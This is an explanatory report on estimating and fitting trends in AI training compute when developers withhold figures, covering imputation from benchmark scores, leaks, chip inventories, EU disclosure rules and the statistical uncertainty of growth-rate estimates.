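In this example, a careful analyst would notice a change, because the largest disclosed model of year 5 is smaller than that of year 4. A gradual loss is harder to see. If the gap between the largest model and the largest disclosed one widens by 0.2 OOM every year, the largest disclosed models are at 24.0, 24.4, 24.8, 25.2, 25.6 and 26.0. These points lie on a straight line with growth of 2.5 times a year, and the fit would not reveal the error.

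Gaps in reporting may have distorted the trend in parameter counts. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, uses Epoch AI's data on notable models to show that the largest reported counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their most resource-intensive models, and Stanford HAI concludes that the reported counts probably understate actual growth.

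The conclusion is reasonable, but the chapter's other data do not prove it. Those data show training compute still rising, but developers could increase compute by training models of the same size on more data. Reported parameter counts could therefore stay flat whether model size was growing rapidly or hardly at all.

The record for training compute may have a similar gap. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known training run. Epoch AI puts compute growth for the largest language models at about 5 times a year. At that rate, the largest run would have been around 2.5e27 FLOP by then. Either no company had released a model trained with that much compute, or one had done so without publishing enough for Epoch AI to identify it.

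Missing figures can also distort comparisons between countries. Stanford HAI finds that US models still use more compute than Chinese ones, but warns that it cannot fully substantiate this for recent years because US developers have not reported their compute. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish enough for outsiders to calculate how many operations training took, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not. The Chinese estimates may therefore be based on better data than the American ones.

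### Gaps that lower the line without tilting it

A constant gap shifts the line without changing its slope, as a constant selection bias does. If the leading developers had never disclosed their compute, the largest known figure would be a tenth of the true one in all six years, so the line would be one order of magnitude too low but its slope would still be 0.6.

A change in disclosure over time changes the slope of a trend line. The next table uses the six-year example again and varies only the number of years for which the true leaders are missing.

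| Leaders missing in | Fitted slope (OOM a year) | Apparent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| no years | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| the last year | 0.46 | 2.9 times |
| the last two years | 0.37 | 2.4 times |
| the last three years | 0.34 | 2.2 times |
| the last four years | 0.37 | 2.4 times |
| the last five years | 0.46 | 2.9 times |
| all six years | 0.60 | 4.0 times |

A loss of disclosure causes the largest error in a trend when it falls in the middle of the series. The error shrinks again as the years after the loss come to outnumber the years before it. The same loss in 2023 can therefore affect a trend that starts in 2010 very differently from one that starts in 2020.

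A return to disclosure would shift the slope the other way. If the leaders' compute figures were missing for the first two years and published for the last four, the fitted slope would be 0.83, and compute would seem to grow by a factor of 6.7 a year. This could happen if new laws led companies to publish figures for new models but not for old ones.

Leaving out frontier models distorts a trend fitted to all models much less than one fitted to the largest. If the training compute of each year's models follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude (OOM), removing the top 5% lowers the yearly average by only 0.11 OOM. If these omissions began halfway through a ten-year series, they would reduce the slope by about 0.016 OOM a year, and growth of 4.0 times a year would look like 3.8.

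A few missing leaders are therefore often acceptable in an estimate of how fast typical models' training compute is growing, but not in a forecast of when the largest models will pass a legal threshold, because that date depends on both the height and the slope of the frontier line. In the six-year example, the largest models actually pass 10²⁷ FLOP just after year 6, but the line fitted to the disclosed models reaches it only well into year 8.

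## Estimating compute for models whose developers disclose nothing

Leaving models with undisclosed compute out of a dataset can flatten a trend, so analysts sometimes estimate the missing figures from other data, a practice statisticians call imputation. For AI models, analysts usually use benchmark scores, but they also use leaks, executives' statements, company accounts and satellite images of data centres.

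### Reading compute from benchmark scores

Models with more training compute tend to score higher, so a score carries some information about compute. Epoch AI extracts it as follows:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, both for models with known training compute and for the undisclosed models.
2. For each benchmark, fit a curve of score against compute to the models with known compute.
3. Read the curve backwards, from an undisclosed model's score to the compute at which the curve reaches that score.
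4. Take the median of the answers from all the benchmarks.
5. Test the method on models with known compute by hiding their figures and estimating them from their scores.

The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that is nearly flat at the bottom, rises in the middle and flattens again at the top. Epoch AI took this choice from its earlier study *How Predictable is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* If x is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute, the curve is

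score = f + (c − f) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where f is the floor (the score from guessing), c is the ceiling, m is the midpoint and k sets the steepness. Solving for x gives

x = m + (1/k) × ln((score − f) / (c − score))

Take an invented test with four possible answers per question, so that guessing scores 25%. Some of the official answers are wrong, and the ceiling is 95%. The fitted midpoint is 24 and the steepness is 2. For an undisclosed model that scores 80%,

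x = 24 + ½ × ln(55 / 15) = 24.65

so its estimated training compute is 4.5e24 FLOP. The next table repeats the calculation for other scores and shows what happens if the score is off by 3 points, which is about the standard error on a test of 200 questions.

| Score | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Range if the score is off by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 2.8e22 | 0 to 6.5e22 |
| 60% | 1.0e24 | 8.2e23 to 1.2e24 |
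| 80% | 4.5e24 | 3.4e24 to 6.1e24 |
| 92% | 3.6e25 | 1.5e25 to no upper limit |

The method works in the middle of the curve but fails near both ends, where a large change in compute barely changes the score. It gives no estimate for scores at or above the curve's 95% ceiling, and that ceiling is itself a guess. If the ceiling were 97%, the estimate for the model scoring 92% would fall from 3.6e25 to 2.0e25, while the estimate for the model scoring 60% would change by only 6%.

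Estimating compute from benchmark scores is difficult for frontier models, which often score near the ceiling on older benchmarks. Harder benchmarks avoid the ceiling, but the models with known compute may all score near the floor on them, leaving little variation to fit a curve to.

Taking the median limits the error from one bad benchmark. If three benchmarks give estimates of 4e24, 7e24 and 3.6e25, the median is 7e24, while the average is more than twice that.

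### How far off the estimates are

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute, refitting the curves to the remaining models and estimating the missing figures.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 times too high |
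| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven estimates are too high, but seven estimates are too few to establish a bias, especially since two of them are for the largest Llama 3 model. The estimate for that model was too low when Epoch AI left only that model out of the fit and too high when Epoch AI left out its whole family, so the estimate depends noticeably on which other models are in the fit.

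The errors could be larger for models whose compute is undisclosed. Epoch AI could run this test only on models with known compute, and the leading closed models (those whose developers keep the weights and training details private) may have been more efficient. The largest error in the table is for DeepSeek-V2, which its developers designed to train cheaply, so greater efficiency may lead to larger errors.

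### Better methods look like more compute

A fitted curve describes the relationship between compute and benchmark score for the reference models. If a developer has better algorithms or cleaner data, its model needs less compute to reach the same score, so the curve overestimates its compute. If the model needs only a third as much compute as the reference models on every benchmark, every estimate will be three times too high, and taking the median will not correct the error.

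To reduce this error, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also chose not to estimate compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models and probably needed less compute to reach its scores.

Using the same reference models year after year would make the estimated compute trend too steep. If the compute needed for a given score halves every year, imputed values would be 2 times too high after one year, 4 times after two and 8 times after three. True growth of 4 times a year would then look like 8 times a year.

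Post-training also distorts the estimates. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that this reduces the pretraining compute needed for the same performance roughly tenfold, though the figure rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. Reasoning models also do more computation while answering, which raises their scores without adding to training compute. Epoch AI therefore does not impute compute values for models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so the method no longer covers much of the frontier.

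Imputed values are also useless for studying how scores depend on compute, because imputing them already assumes a relationship between the two. If 20 of the 50 points in such a study came from a fitted curve, they would lie close to that curve whatever the true relationship was, and the fit would look tighter than it should. A study of algorithmic progress would have the same problem, since imputation assumes that every model with undisclosed compute is as efficient as the reference models. Epoch AI tells users to exclude imputed values from such work and records the estimation method for each model so that they can.

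### Leaks and public statements

The best-known estimate from a leak is for GPT-4. In July 2023, four months after OpenAI withheld the model's details, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a report on its design. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) describes how the report's claims spread on Twitter. According to those claims, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which are active in each forward pass.

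A summary that circulated online also listed about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilization. The hardware method gives an estimate of 1.9e25 to 2.4e25 FLOP from those figures, and Epoch AI lists 2.1e25.

That range is narrow only because it depends on the leak being true. Under Epoch AI's "Speculative" grade for GPT-4, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.8e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP, so the leak could be far off. The Decoder notes that the report matched earlier claims about GPT-4, but those claims could all repeat the same rumour.

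An error in GPT-4's compute figure would also affect figures derived from it for other models. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4e24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead entered 1.0e25 FLOP, because Inflection-2.5 outperformed the earlier Inflection-2, which had used that much.

Executives sometimes mention what a model cost to train. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train", and the company made similar comments about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From those comments, Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP. The range is wide because the comments are vague and because the compute a dollar buys depends on the hardware's rental price and utilization.

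Epoch AI's figure of about 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 also relies on public statements, which Epoch AI calls "often vague". Epoch AI started from what was known about the training of xAI's previous model, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. The result was 246 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the hardware method gives

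246e6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989e12 FLOP/s × utilization = 8.8e26 FLOP × utilization

At the usual utilization of 30–50%, that is 2.6e26 to 4.4e26 FLOP. Reaching 5e26 would take 57%. xAI may have done some of the training with 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's peak speed, or Epoch AI's two figures may rest on different assumptions. The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in xAI's statements, but it matters if 5e26 is treated as exact.

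Epoch AI also calculated the cost of the run from rental prices, and again from the purchase price of the chips plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. Both calculations start from the same estimate of chip use, so their agreement does not show that the compute estimate is right.

### Counting the chips

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, allows a comparison between imputation and an estimate from hardware. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The evidence included satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and an outside estimate of its size. At 40% utilization, these ranges give 1.2e26 to 5.6e26 FLOP. Imputation from benchmark scores gave 6.4e25 FLOP, about half the lowest hardware estimate.

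Whether the estimate for GPT-4.5 exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP therefore depends on the method. The hardware range seems more credible, partly because Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, described the project as aiming for "another 10x jump" (quoted in Lockwood's notes *GPT 4.5*). If he meant ten times as many operations as GPT-4, the target based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 would be 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well inside the hardware range.

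Tootoonchian said that OpenAI had to train GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster because no single cluster had enough compute. An estimate based on satellite images of one site could therefore be too low if some of the chips were elsewhere, or too high if the chips at that site were running several jobs at once.

Lockwood takes the price of GPT-4.5 as another sign of its size. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input and 10 times as much for output as it did for GPT-4o. A high price may well reflect a large model, but it also includes the profit margin, and it gives no information about the amount of training data.

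Chip inventories cover a whole company instead of one training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates these inventories for five developers at the end of 2025. It uses H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its 8-bit speed relative to an H100.

| Developer | Median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
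| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

The OpenAI figure starts from the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this capacity into H100-equivalents. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.3 million of them. The newer GB200 has the computing power of 2.53 H100s and uses about 2,090 watts, so a fleet of only GB200s would come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's mix of chips matched NVIDIA's sales over time, so its estimate falls between the two.

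As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by the going price per chip-hour. For the end of 2025, this gave 1.64 million, close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, it gave 506,000, about a third more than the 384,000 estimated from power, though the intervals overlap.

The evidence for the other developers is weaker. The 1.4-gigawatt figure for Anthropic comes from a memo to investors by OpenAI, a competitor. The memo puts Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI offers several explanations, including cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year. For Google and Meta, the main difficulty is telling how much of the company's huge computing fleet its AI lab uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites Google's statement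 that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's own models.

Company filings alone add little to these estimates. NVIDIA wrote in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting its chips through cloud providers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so it is very likely the company in question. Companies often mention a customer this way when it accounts for 10% of revenue, but NVIDIA's wording is too vague to tell whether OpenAI reached that share.

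An inventory is most useful as an upper bound on a training run. If OpenAI had put all 1.74 million H100-equivalents on one run for 90 days, at 40% utilization and 16-bit speed, it would have reached about 5.4e27 FLOP, so a claim that it trained a model with 1e29 FLOP in 2025 would be wrong. But the fleet also serves users and runs experiments. If half of it went to research and a tenth of that half to one final run, the run would reach only 2.7e26 FLOP in the same time. The inventory is compatible with both figures, which differ by a factor of 20.

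### GPT-5 and the failure of extrapolation

An analyst with no other evidence might estimate a model's undisclosed compute from the existing trend line. This estimate can be very wrong, as it would be for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

Before GPT-5, OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. Extrapolating from the estimate for GPT-4 gives about 2e27 FLOP for GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a rounder figure of 1e27. But Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and in a 2026 table it estimated 6.6e25 FLOP for GPT-5. If that estimate is right, the extrapolated figures are 15 to 30 times too high.

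Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI's incentives. The new reasoning techniques improved models so much that OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller model. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required slow and expensive experiments. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something because Anthropic's models were better at coding. These incentives explain why a smaller training run would have made sense, but they don't show how much compute it used.

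The 6.6e25 figure is graded "Speculative", so the true value could be anywhere from 2.1e24 to 2.0e27 FLOP, a range that includes Transformer's extrapolated value. The chip inventory provides some independent support for a lower figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. At 40% utilization, a run of 1e27 FLOP would have occupied 84% of them for 90 days. OpenAI added chips quickly during 2025, so such a run can't be ruled out, but it would have left little computing capacity for users or other research.

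Epoch AI thinks the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, probably rose, since OpenAI's projected spending on research computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's training compute would also be higher if it included the training of any larger model that generated data for GPT-5.

Other leading models besides GPT-5 also fell below the trend. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. The largest models were often not the best. Filling in missing compute figures from the trend line would have hidden this, because each imputed value would have made growth appear to continue.

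### Counting models above 10²⁵ FLOP

In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but could not rule them out.

Only nine of the 33 models have estimates that Epoch AI calls high-precision, while 14 are low-precision and 10 are speculative. Eight of the 33 have no figure at all. For instance, Epoch AI included OpenAI's video generator Sora because users preferred its output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which had used slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and because OpenAI had more compute available.

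The true number could therefore be below 33 or above 55. Epoch AI imputed 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for both Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and an error of average size could put either of them below the 10²⁵ threshold. The number could exceed 55 because Epoch AI looked for lesser-known language models by searching for scores at least as good as those of the weakest models known to have passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and this search would miss a large model with poor scores.

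A better count would add up each model's probability of being above the threshold. Suppose that imputation errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.4 OOM, which roughly fits the test results. A model with an estimate of 1.6e25 then has about a 70% chance of being above the threshold and adds 0.7 to the expected count. A model with an estimate of 7e24 adds 0.35. This method uses the information in both lists and does not treat a model estimated just above the threshold as certain to exceed it.

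When there is too little evidence to assign probabilities, listing confirmed and possible models separately is still better than keeping a single list. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found 81 models above 10²³ FLOP and 86 more that might be. Including the unconfirmed models more than doubled the total but left the mix of language, image and other models broadly the same. The ranking of developers changed more, with Anthropic and Alibaba moving up, so a reader can trust the mix more than the ranking.

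### Eleven imputed models in a study of China

Imputation sometimes makes little difference. When Epoch AI compared compute growth in China and elsewhere in January 2025, its data lacked compute figures for several important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It imputed 11 values from benchmark scores and found that they did not noticeably change the results. Epoch AI had narrowed the data to language and multimodal models near the frontier in each region, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

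The effect is small, as one would expect with that many models. Suppose, pessimistically, that all 11 were the most recent of the 60 non-Chinese models and that each compute estimate was 2.2 times too high. If the 60 were spread evenly over seven years, the slope would be too steep by 0.044 OOM a year, and true growth of 4.8 times a year would look like 5.3. If some estimates were too high and others too low, the errors would mostly cancel.

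Other choices in the study affected the trend more than the 11 estimates did. A different rule for choosing where the fitted line could bend or jump would have raised the estimated growth rate for China from 2.9x to 3.5x per year. The stable result shows only that this trend did not depend on the 11 estimates, not that they were accurate. The same estimates could determine how many models are counted as above 10²⁵ FLOP.

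### Carrying the uncertainty into the trend

If a dataset lists only one imputed compute value per model, a guess looks like a measurement. Fitting a line in the ordinary way then ignores the uncertainty in those guesses, so the interval around the slope will be too narrow.

Multiple imputation corrects this. The analyst draws several plausible values for each missing figure, fits the trend once for each set of draws, and combines the slopes. The variance of the combined slope is

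T = W + (1 + 1/M) × B

where W is the average squared standard error from the separate fits, B is the variance between their slopes, and M is the number of fits. Suppose five fits give slopes of 0.58, 0.61, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.57 OOM a year, each with a standard error of 0.04. The average slope is 0.60, W is 0.0016 and B is 0.00075, so

T = 0.0016 + 1.2 × 0.00075 = 0.0025

The standard error is the square root of T, or 0.05. The rough 90% interval for yearly growth widens from 3.4–4.6 times to 3.3–4.8 times.

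The draws should include errors that the models share. If a benchmark curve is wrong, the values read from it will all be too high or all too low, so drawing each model's error separately would make the interval too narrow. The simplest remedy is to refit the curves to a new random sample of the reference models before each set of draws. Epoch AI handles a similar problem in its chip estimates by drawing Anthropic's spending for 2024 and 2025 with a correlation of 0.5, since a reporting mistake for one year makes a mistake for the other more likely.

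A common mistake when combining ranges is to multiply the low ends together and the high ends together. This makes the result too wide, because both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. For example, Epoch AI gives 10th and 90th percentiles for the size of GPT-4.5's cluster and the length of its training run. Multiplying the two low values and the two high values gives 1.2e26 to 5.6e26 FLOP. If the inputs are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 1.5e26 to 4.6e26 FLOP, before allowing for uncertainty in utilization.

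When nobody can say which values are likely, the analyst can fit the trend with the lowest and the highest plausible values. In the six-year example from the previous section, developers did not disclose compute for the leading models of the last two years. The largest disclosed models, at 25.4 and 26.0 on the logarithmic scale, give the lowest plausible values. Suppose chip inventories show that the leading models could not have exceeded 26.9 and 27.5. The slope then lies between 0.37 and 0.71 OOM a year, which means compute grew 2.4 to 5.2 times a year. The range is wide, but it contains the true value of 4.0 and does not depend on benchmark scores.

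### Closed models in 2026 and what the law requires

Nobody seems to have published a training compute estimate for a closed frontier model released in 2026. Epoch AI's table that includes GPT-5 has no compute figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May, Epoch AI noted that its data on closed frontier models were limited after early 2025. In September, it still named Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

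In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) invited predictions on whether anyone would train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. If the developer does not disclose the model's compute, the answer may depend on an outsider's estimate.

European regulators can get compute figures that developers do not publish. The documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep is listed in Annex XI of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. It includes the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Article 53 requires developers to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. If a model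 reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, Article 52 also requires its developer to notify the Commission within two weeks.

Training compute figures will be comparable only if developers count in the same way, and the European Commission consulted in 2025 on how they should estimate it. But developers do not have to publish their estimates. The Commission explains in its July 2025 guidelines that the summary they must publish covers the content used for training.

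The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which could give outsiders a lower bound of 10²⁵ FLOP on the training compute of some closed models. Being listed doesn't by itself establish that bound, because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities.

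## How uncertain a trend is when it rests on few models

Even if every developer published its compute, a fitted growth rate would still be uncertain. Models released in the same month can differ in compute by a factor of ten or a hundred, so a different sample from the same years would give a different line. The standard error of the slope estimates how much the slope would vary from sample to sample.

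### The standard error of a slope

Fitting a trend to compute on a logarithmic scale is called log-linear regression. It treats each model as a point near a straight line:

log₁₀ Cᵢ = a + b·tᵢ + eᵢ

where Cᵢ is the training compute of model i, tᵢ is its date in years and eᵢ is its residual, the distance above or below the line. Least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. The typical size of a residual is the scatter,

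s = √( Σeᵢ² / (n − 2) )

where n is the number of models. The standard error of the slope is then

SE(b) = s / (σₜ × √n)

where σₜ is the standard deviation of the dates. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. The exact multiplier is 1.98 for 100 models and 2.31 for ten, because a small sample also gives a less certain estimate of the scatter.

For example, a trend might have a slope of 0.6 OOM a year (growth of 4 times a year), a scatter of 1 OOM and dates spread evenly over four years. The standard deviation of evenly spread dates is the time span divided by √12, which is 1.15 years here. With ten models, the standard error of the slope is 1 / (1.15 × √10) = 0.27 OOM a year.

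| | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error (OOM a year) | 0.27 | 0.087 |
| 95% interval for the slope | −0.03 to 1.23 | 0.43 to 0.77 |
| 95% interval for yearly growth | 0.9 to 17 times | 2.7 to 5.9 times |

With ten models, the data are compatible with anything from a slight yearly decline in compute to 17-fold yearly growth. The table also assumes that the sample's slope equals the true slope, but about a third of ten-model samples would give an estimate below 2.1 or above 7.5 times a year.

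A scatter of 1 OOM is realistic for a broad sample. Sevilla and colleagues report an R² of 0.33 for 79 models from 2016 to 2022, so the line accounts for a third of the variance in log compute. If the dates were spread evenly, the scatter would be about 1.3 OOM. The same calculation gives 0.4 OOM for their 19 large-scale models. With ten models and a scatter of 0.4 OOM, the interval in the example would narrow to between 2.2 and 7.1 times a year. A small sample of similar models can therefore be more informative than a larger mixed one.

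By the same formula, a longer time span also reduces the standard error. Spreading the same ten models over eight years instead of four halves it, which would otherwise take four times as many models. This only helps if growth was constant over the eight years.

### Doubling times when growth may be zero

The doubling time in months is 3.61 / b, where b is the slope. Because b is in the denominator, a symmetrical interval for the slope gives a lopsided one for the doubling time. In the example with 100 models, the estimate is 6.0 months and the interval runs from 4.7 to 8.4, so it extends 1.3 months below the estimate and 2.4 months above it.

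With ten models, the slope's interval runs from −0.03 to 1.23, and it can't be converted into an ordinary interval for the doubling time because it includes zero. As the slope falls towards zero, the doubling time grows without limit, and just below zero it becomes a large negative number, which means that compute is halving. The interval therefore covers any doubling time longer than 2.9 months, no growth at all, and a decline that halves compute no faster than about once a decade.

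Sevilla and colleagues had only 13 game-playing models from 2009 to 2022. Their resampling method gave a median doubling time of 4.6 months for compute, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 35.5 months. The negative lower end means that compute halves every 4.1 months, not that it grows very fast.

The interval came from sorting the doubling times of 1,000 resampled trends. Sorting puts trends with slightly negative slopes at the bottom of the list and those with slightly positive slopes at the top, although both are nearly flat. As a result, the interval includes a doubling time of one day, which the data do not support, and excludes a doubling time of 50 months, which the data do support.

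The slope for the same 13 models is much easier to interpret. It is 0.8 OOM a year, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.1, so compute may have grown as much as 13-fold a year or not at all. Sevilla and colleagues could not find a consistent trend in games. They suggested that the data were too sparse, that different games might scale differently, or that the field had not advanced systematically.

An analyst should therefore calculate the interval for the slope first, and convert it to doubling times only if both ends are clearly positive.

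### The bootstrap

Sevilla and colleagues did not use the standard-error formula for their intervals. They used the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new samples by resampling the one that the analyst has:

1. Draw n models at random from the n in the dataset, putting each one back after drawing it. Some models appear several times, and about a third do not appear at all.
2. Multiply each compute value by a random factor between ½ and 2, to allow for errors in the estimates.
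3. Fit a line and record its slope and doubling time.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The formula and the bootstrap give similar intervals when the sample is large. For 91 models from 2012 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues report a doubling time of 5.7 months, with a bootstrap interval of 4.9 to 6.7. The formula, applied to their R² of 0.58, gives 4.8 to 6.9. For the 19 large-scale models, the formula gives 7.8 to 16.9 months, but the bootstrap gives 7.9 to 25.6. The bootstrap's upper limit is probably so much higher because the slope depends heavily on a few models, which some resamples leave out.

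The random factor in step 2 has little effect. It adds a scatter of 0.17 OOM, which widens an interval by less than 2% when the models already scatter by 1 OOM. Strictly, it counts the same errors twice, because errors in the compute estimates are already part of the models' scatter around the line.

The bootstrap can be badly wrong for very small samples because it only reuses the models in the sample. With two models and no random factor, every resample containing both would give the same line and the others would give none, so the interval would have zero width even though two models are almost no evidence of a trend. Resampling can also produce implausibly steep lines when the models drawn all date from within a few months of each other. For seven record-setting models from 2016 to 2022, the bootstrap interval for the slope is 0.3 to 1.6 OOM a year, or growth of 2 to 40 times a year.

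Both methods assume that the models are independent. Models that share a developer, a base model or a training dataset often lie above or below the line together. If m models in a family have about the same date and their residuals have a correlation of r, the variance of the slope increases by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

For 100 models in 20 families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 3. The sample then gives about as much information as 33 independent models, and the interval in the earlier example widens from 2.7–5.9× to roughly 2–8× per year. The bootstrap can account for this correlation if the analyst resamples whole families instead of single models.

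A trend can fit a few models closely and still be misleading. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, the seven large-scale models from September 2015 to December 2017 lie very close to a line (R² = 0.95) and give a doubling time of 3.0 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.5. The next 15, up to February 2022, give 8.7 months, with an interval of 5.4 to 14.6. Probably more than half of the first seven were closely related programs from one company, since the period begins with DeepMind's AlphaGo Fan and ends with its AlphaZero, and AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero came out in between. Growth may also really have slowed after 2017, and an interval calculated from the earlier models could not account for that.

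### Random and systematic errors

Random errors are as likely to make a compute estimate too high as too low, and they differ from model to model. Suppose that each of the 100 estimates in the example has a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way, as in Epoch AI's "Confident" grade. The errors then have a standard deviation of 0.29 OOM. Independent sources of scatter combine as squares:

√(1² + 0.29²) = 1.04 OOM

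The interval for yearly growth widens only slightly, from 2.7–5.9 to 2.6–6.0 times. Checking every entry more carefully would barely improve this trend estimate, because the real differences between models are much larger than the errors in the entries.

Systematic errors push many estimates in the same direction. If these errors change over time, they can change the slope of the fitted trend. Suppose the estimates are correct at the start of a four-year period but fall steadily further below the true values, until they are 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) too low at the end. The slope falls by 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 OOM a year, and true growth of 4.0 times a year appears to be 3.0 times a year.

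| Models | 95% interval for yearly growth |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 to 13 times |
| 100 | 2.0 to 4.4 times |
| 1,000 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |

The first two intervals still contain the true rate, but only because they are wide. With 1,000 models, the interval is narrow and excludes the true rate. The residuals would reveal neither this problem nor a gradual loss of disclosure.

If chip utilization rises by a factor of 1.1 a year but the person compiling the data assumes a constant 30%, they will estimate that training compute grows 3.6 times a year when it actually grows 4.0 times. Growing secrecy at the frontier or growing amounts of unrecorded post-training compute could cause a larger error.

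### Choices that the interval leaves out

An interval describes the uncertainty of one analysis. It doesn't include how much the estimated trend might change if another careful analyst chose a different period, treatment of outliers or curve shape.

Moving the start date sometimes makes no difference. Sevilla and colleagues got a doubling time of 5.6 months when they started in 2010 and 5.7 when they started in 2012. But splitting their data at the release of AlphaZero gives a surprising result:

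| Period | Models | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8 to 6.2 | 9.5 times |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3 to 7.1 | 6.3 times |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.8 | 4.3 times |

Growth was faster in both parts than in the whole because the two trend lines do not meet. The first ends at about 1e21 FLOP and the second starts some 20 times lower, at about 5e19, so a single line through all the models has to be flatter than either. DeepMind's very large game-playing systems probably caused the gap by raising the end of the first line.

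Adding a breakpoint, a date at which the slope may change, makes the slope estimates much less precise. If an analyst splits the 100 models in the example into two halves of two years each, the standard error of each slope is 0.24 OOM a year, nearly three times that of the full line. The slopes would have to differ by about 0.69 OOM a year for the change to be statistically significant. If growth rose from 4 to 15 times a year halfway through, the test would probably fail to detect it. An analyst who tries many dates and keeps the best-fitting one will also often find a break in data that have none, unless the test accounts for the number of dates tried.

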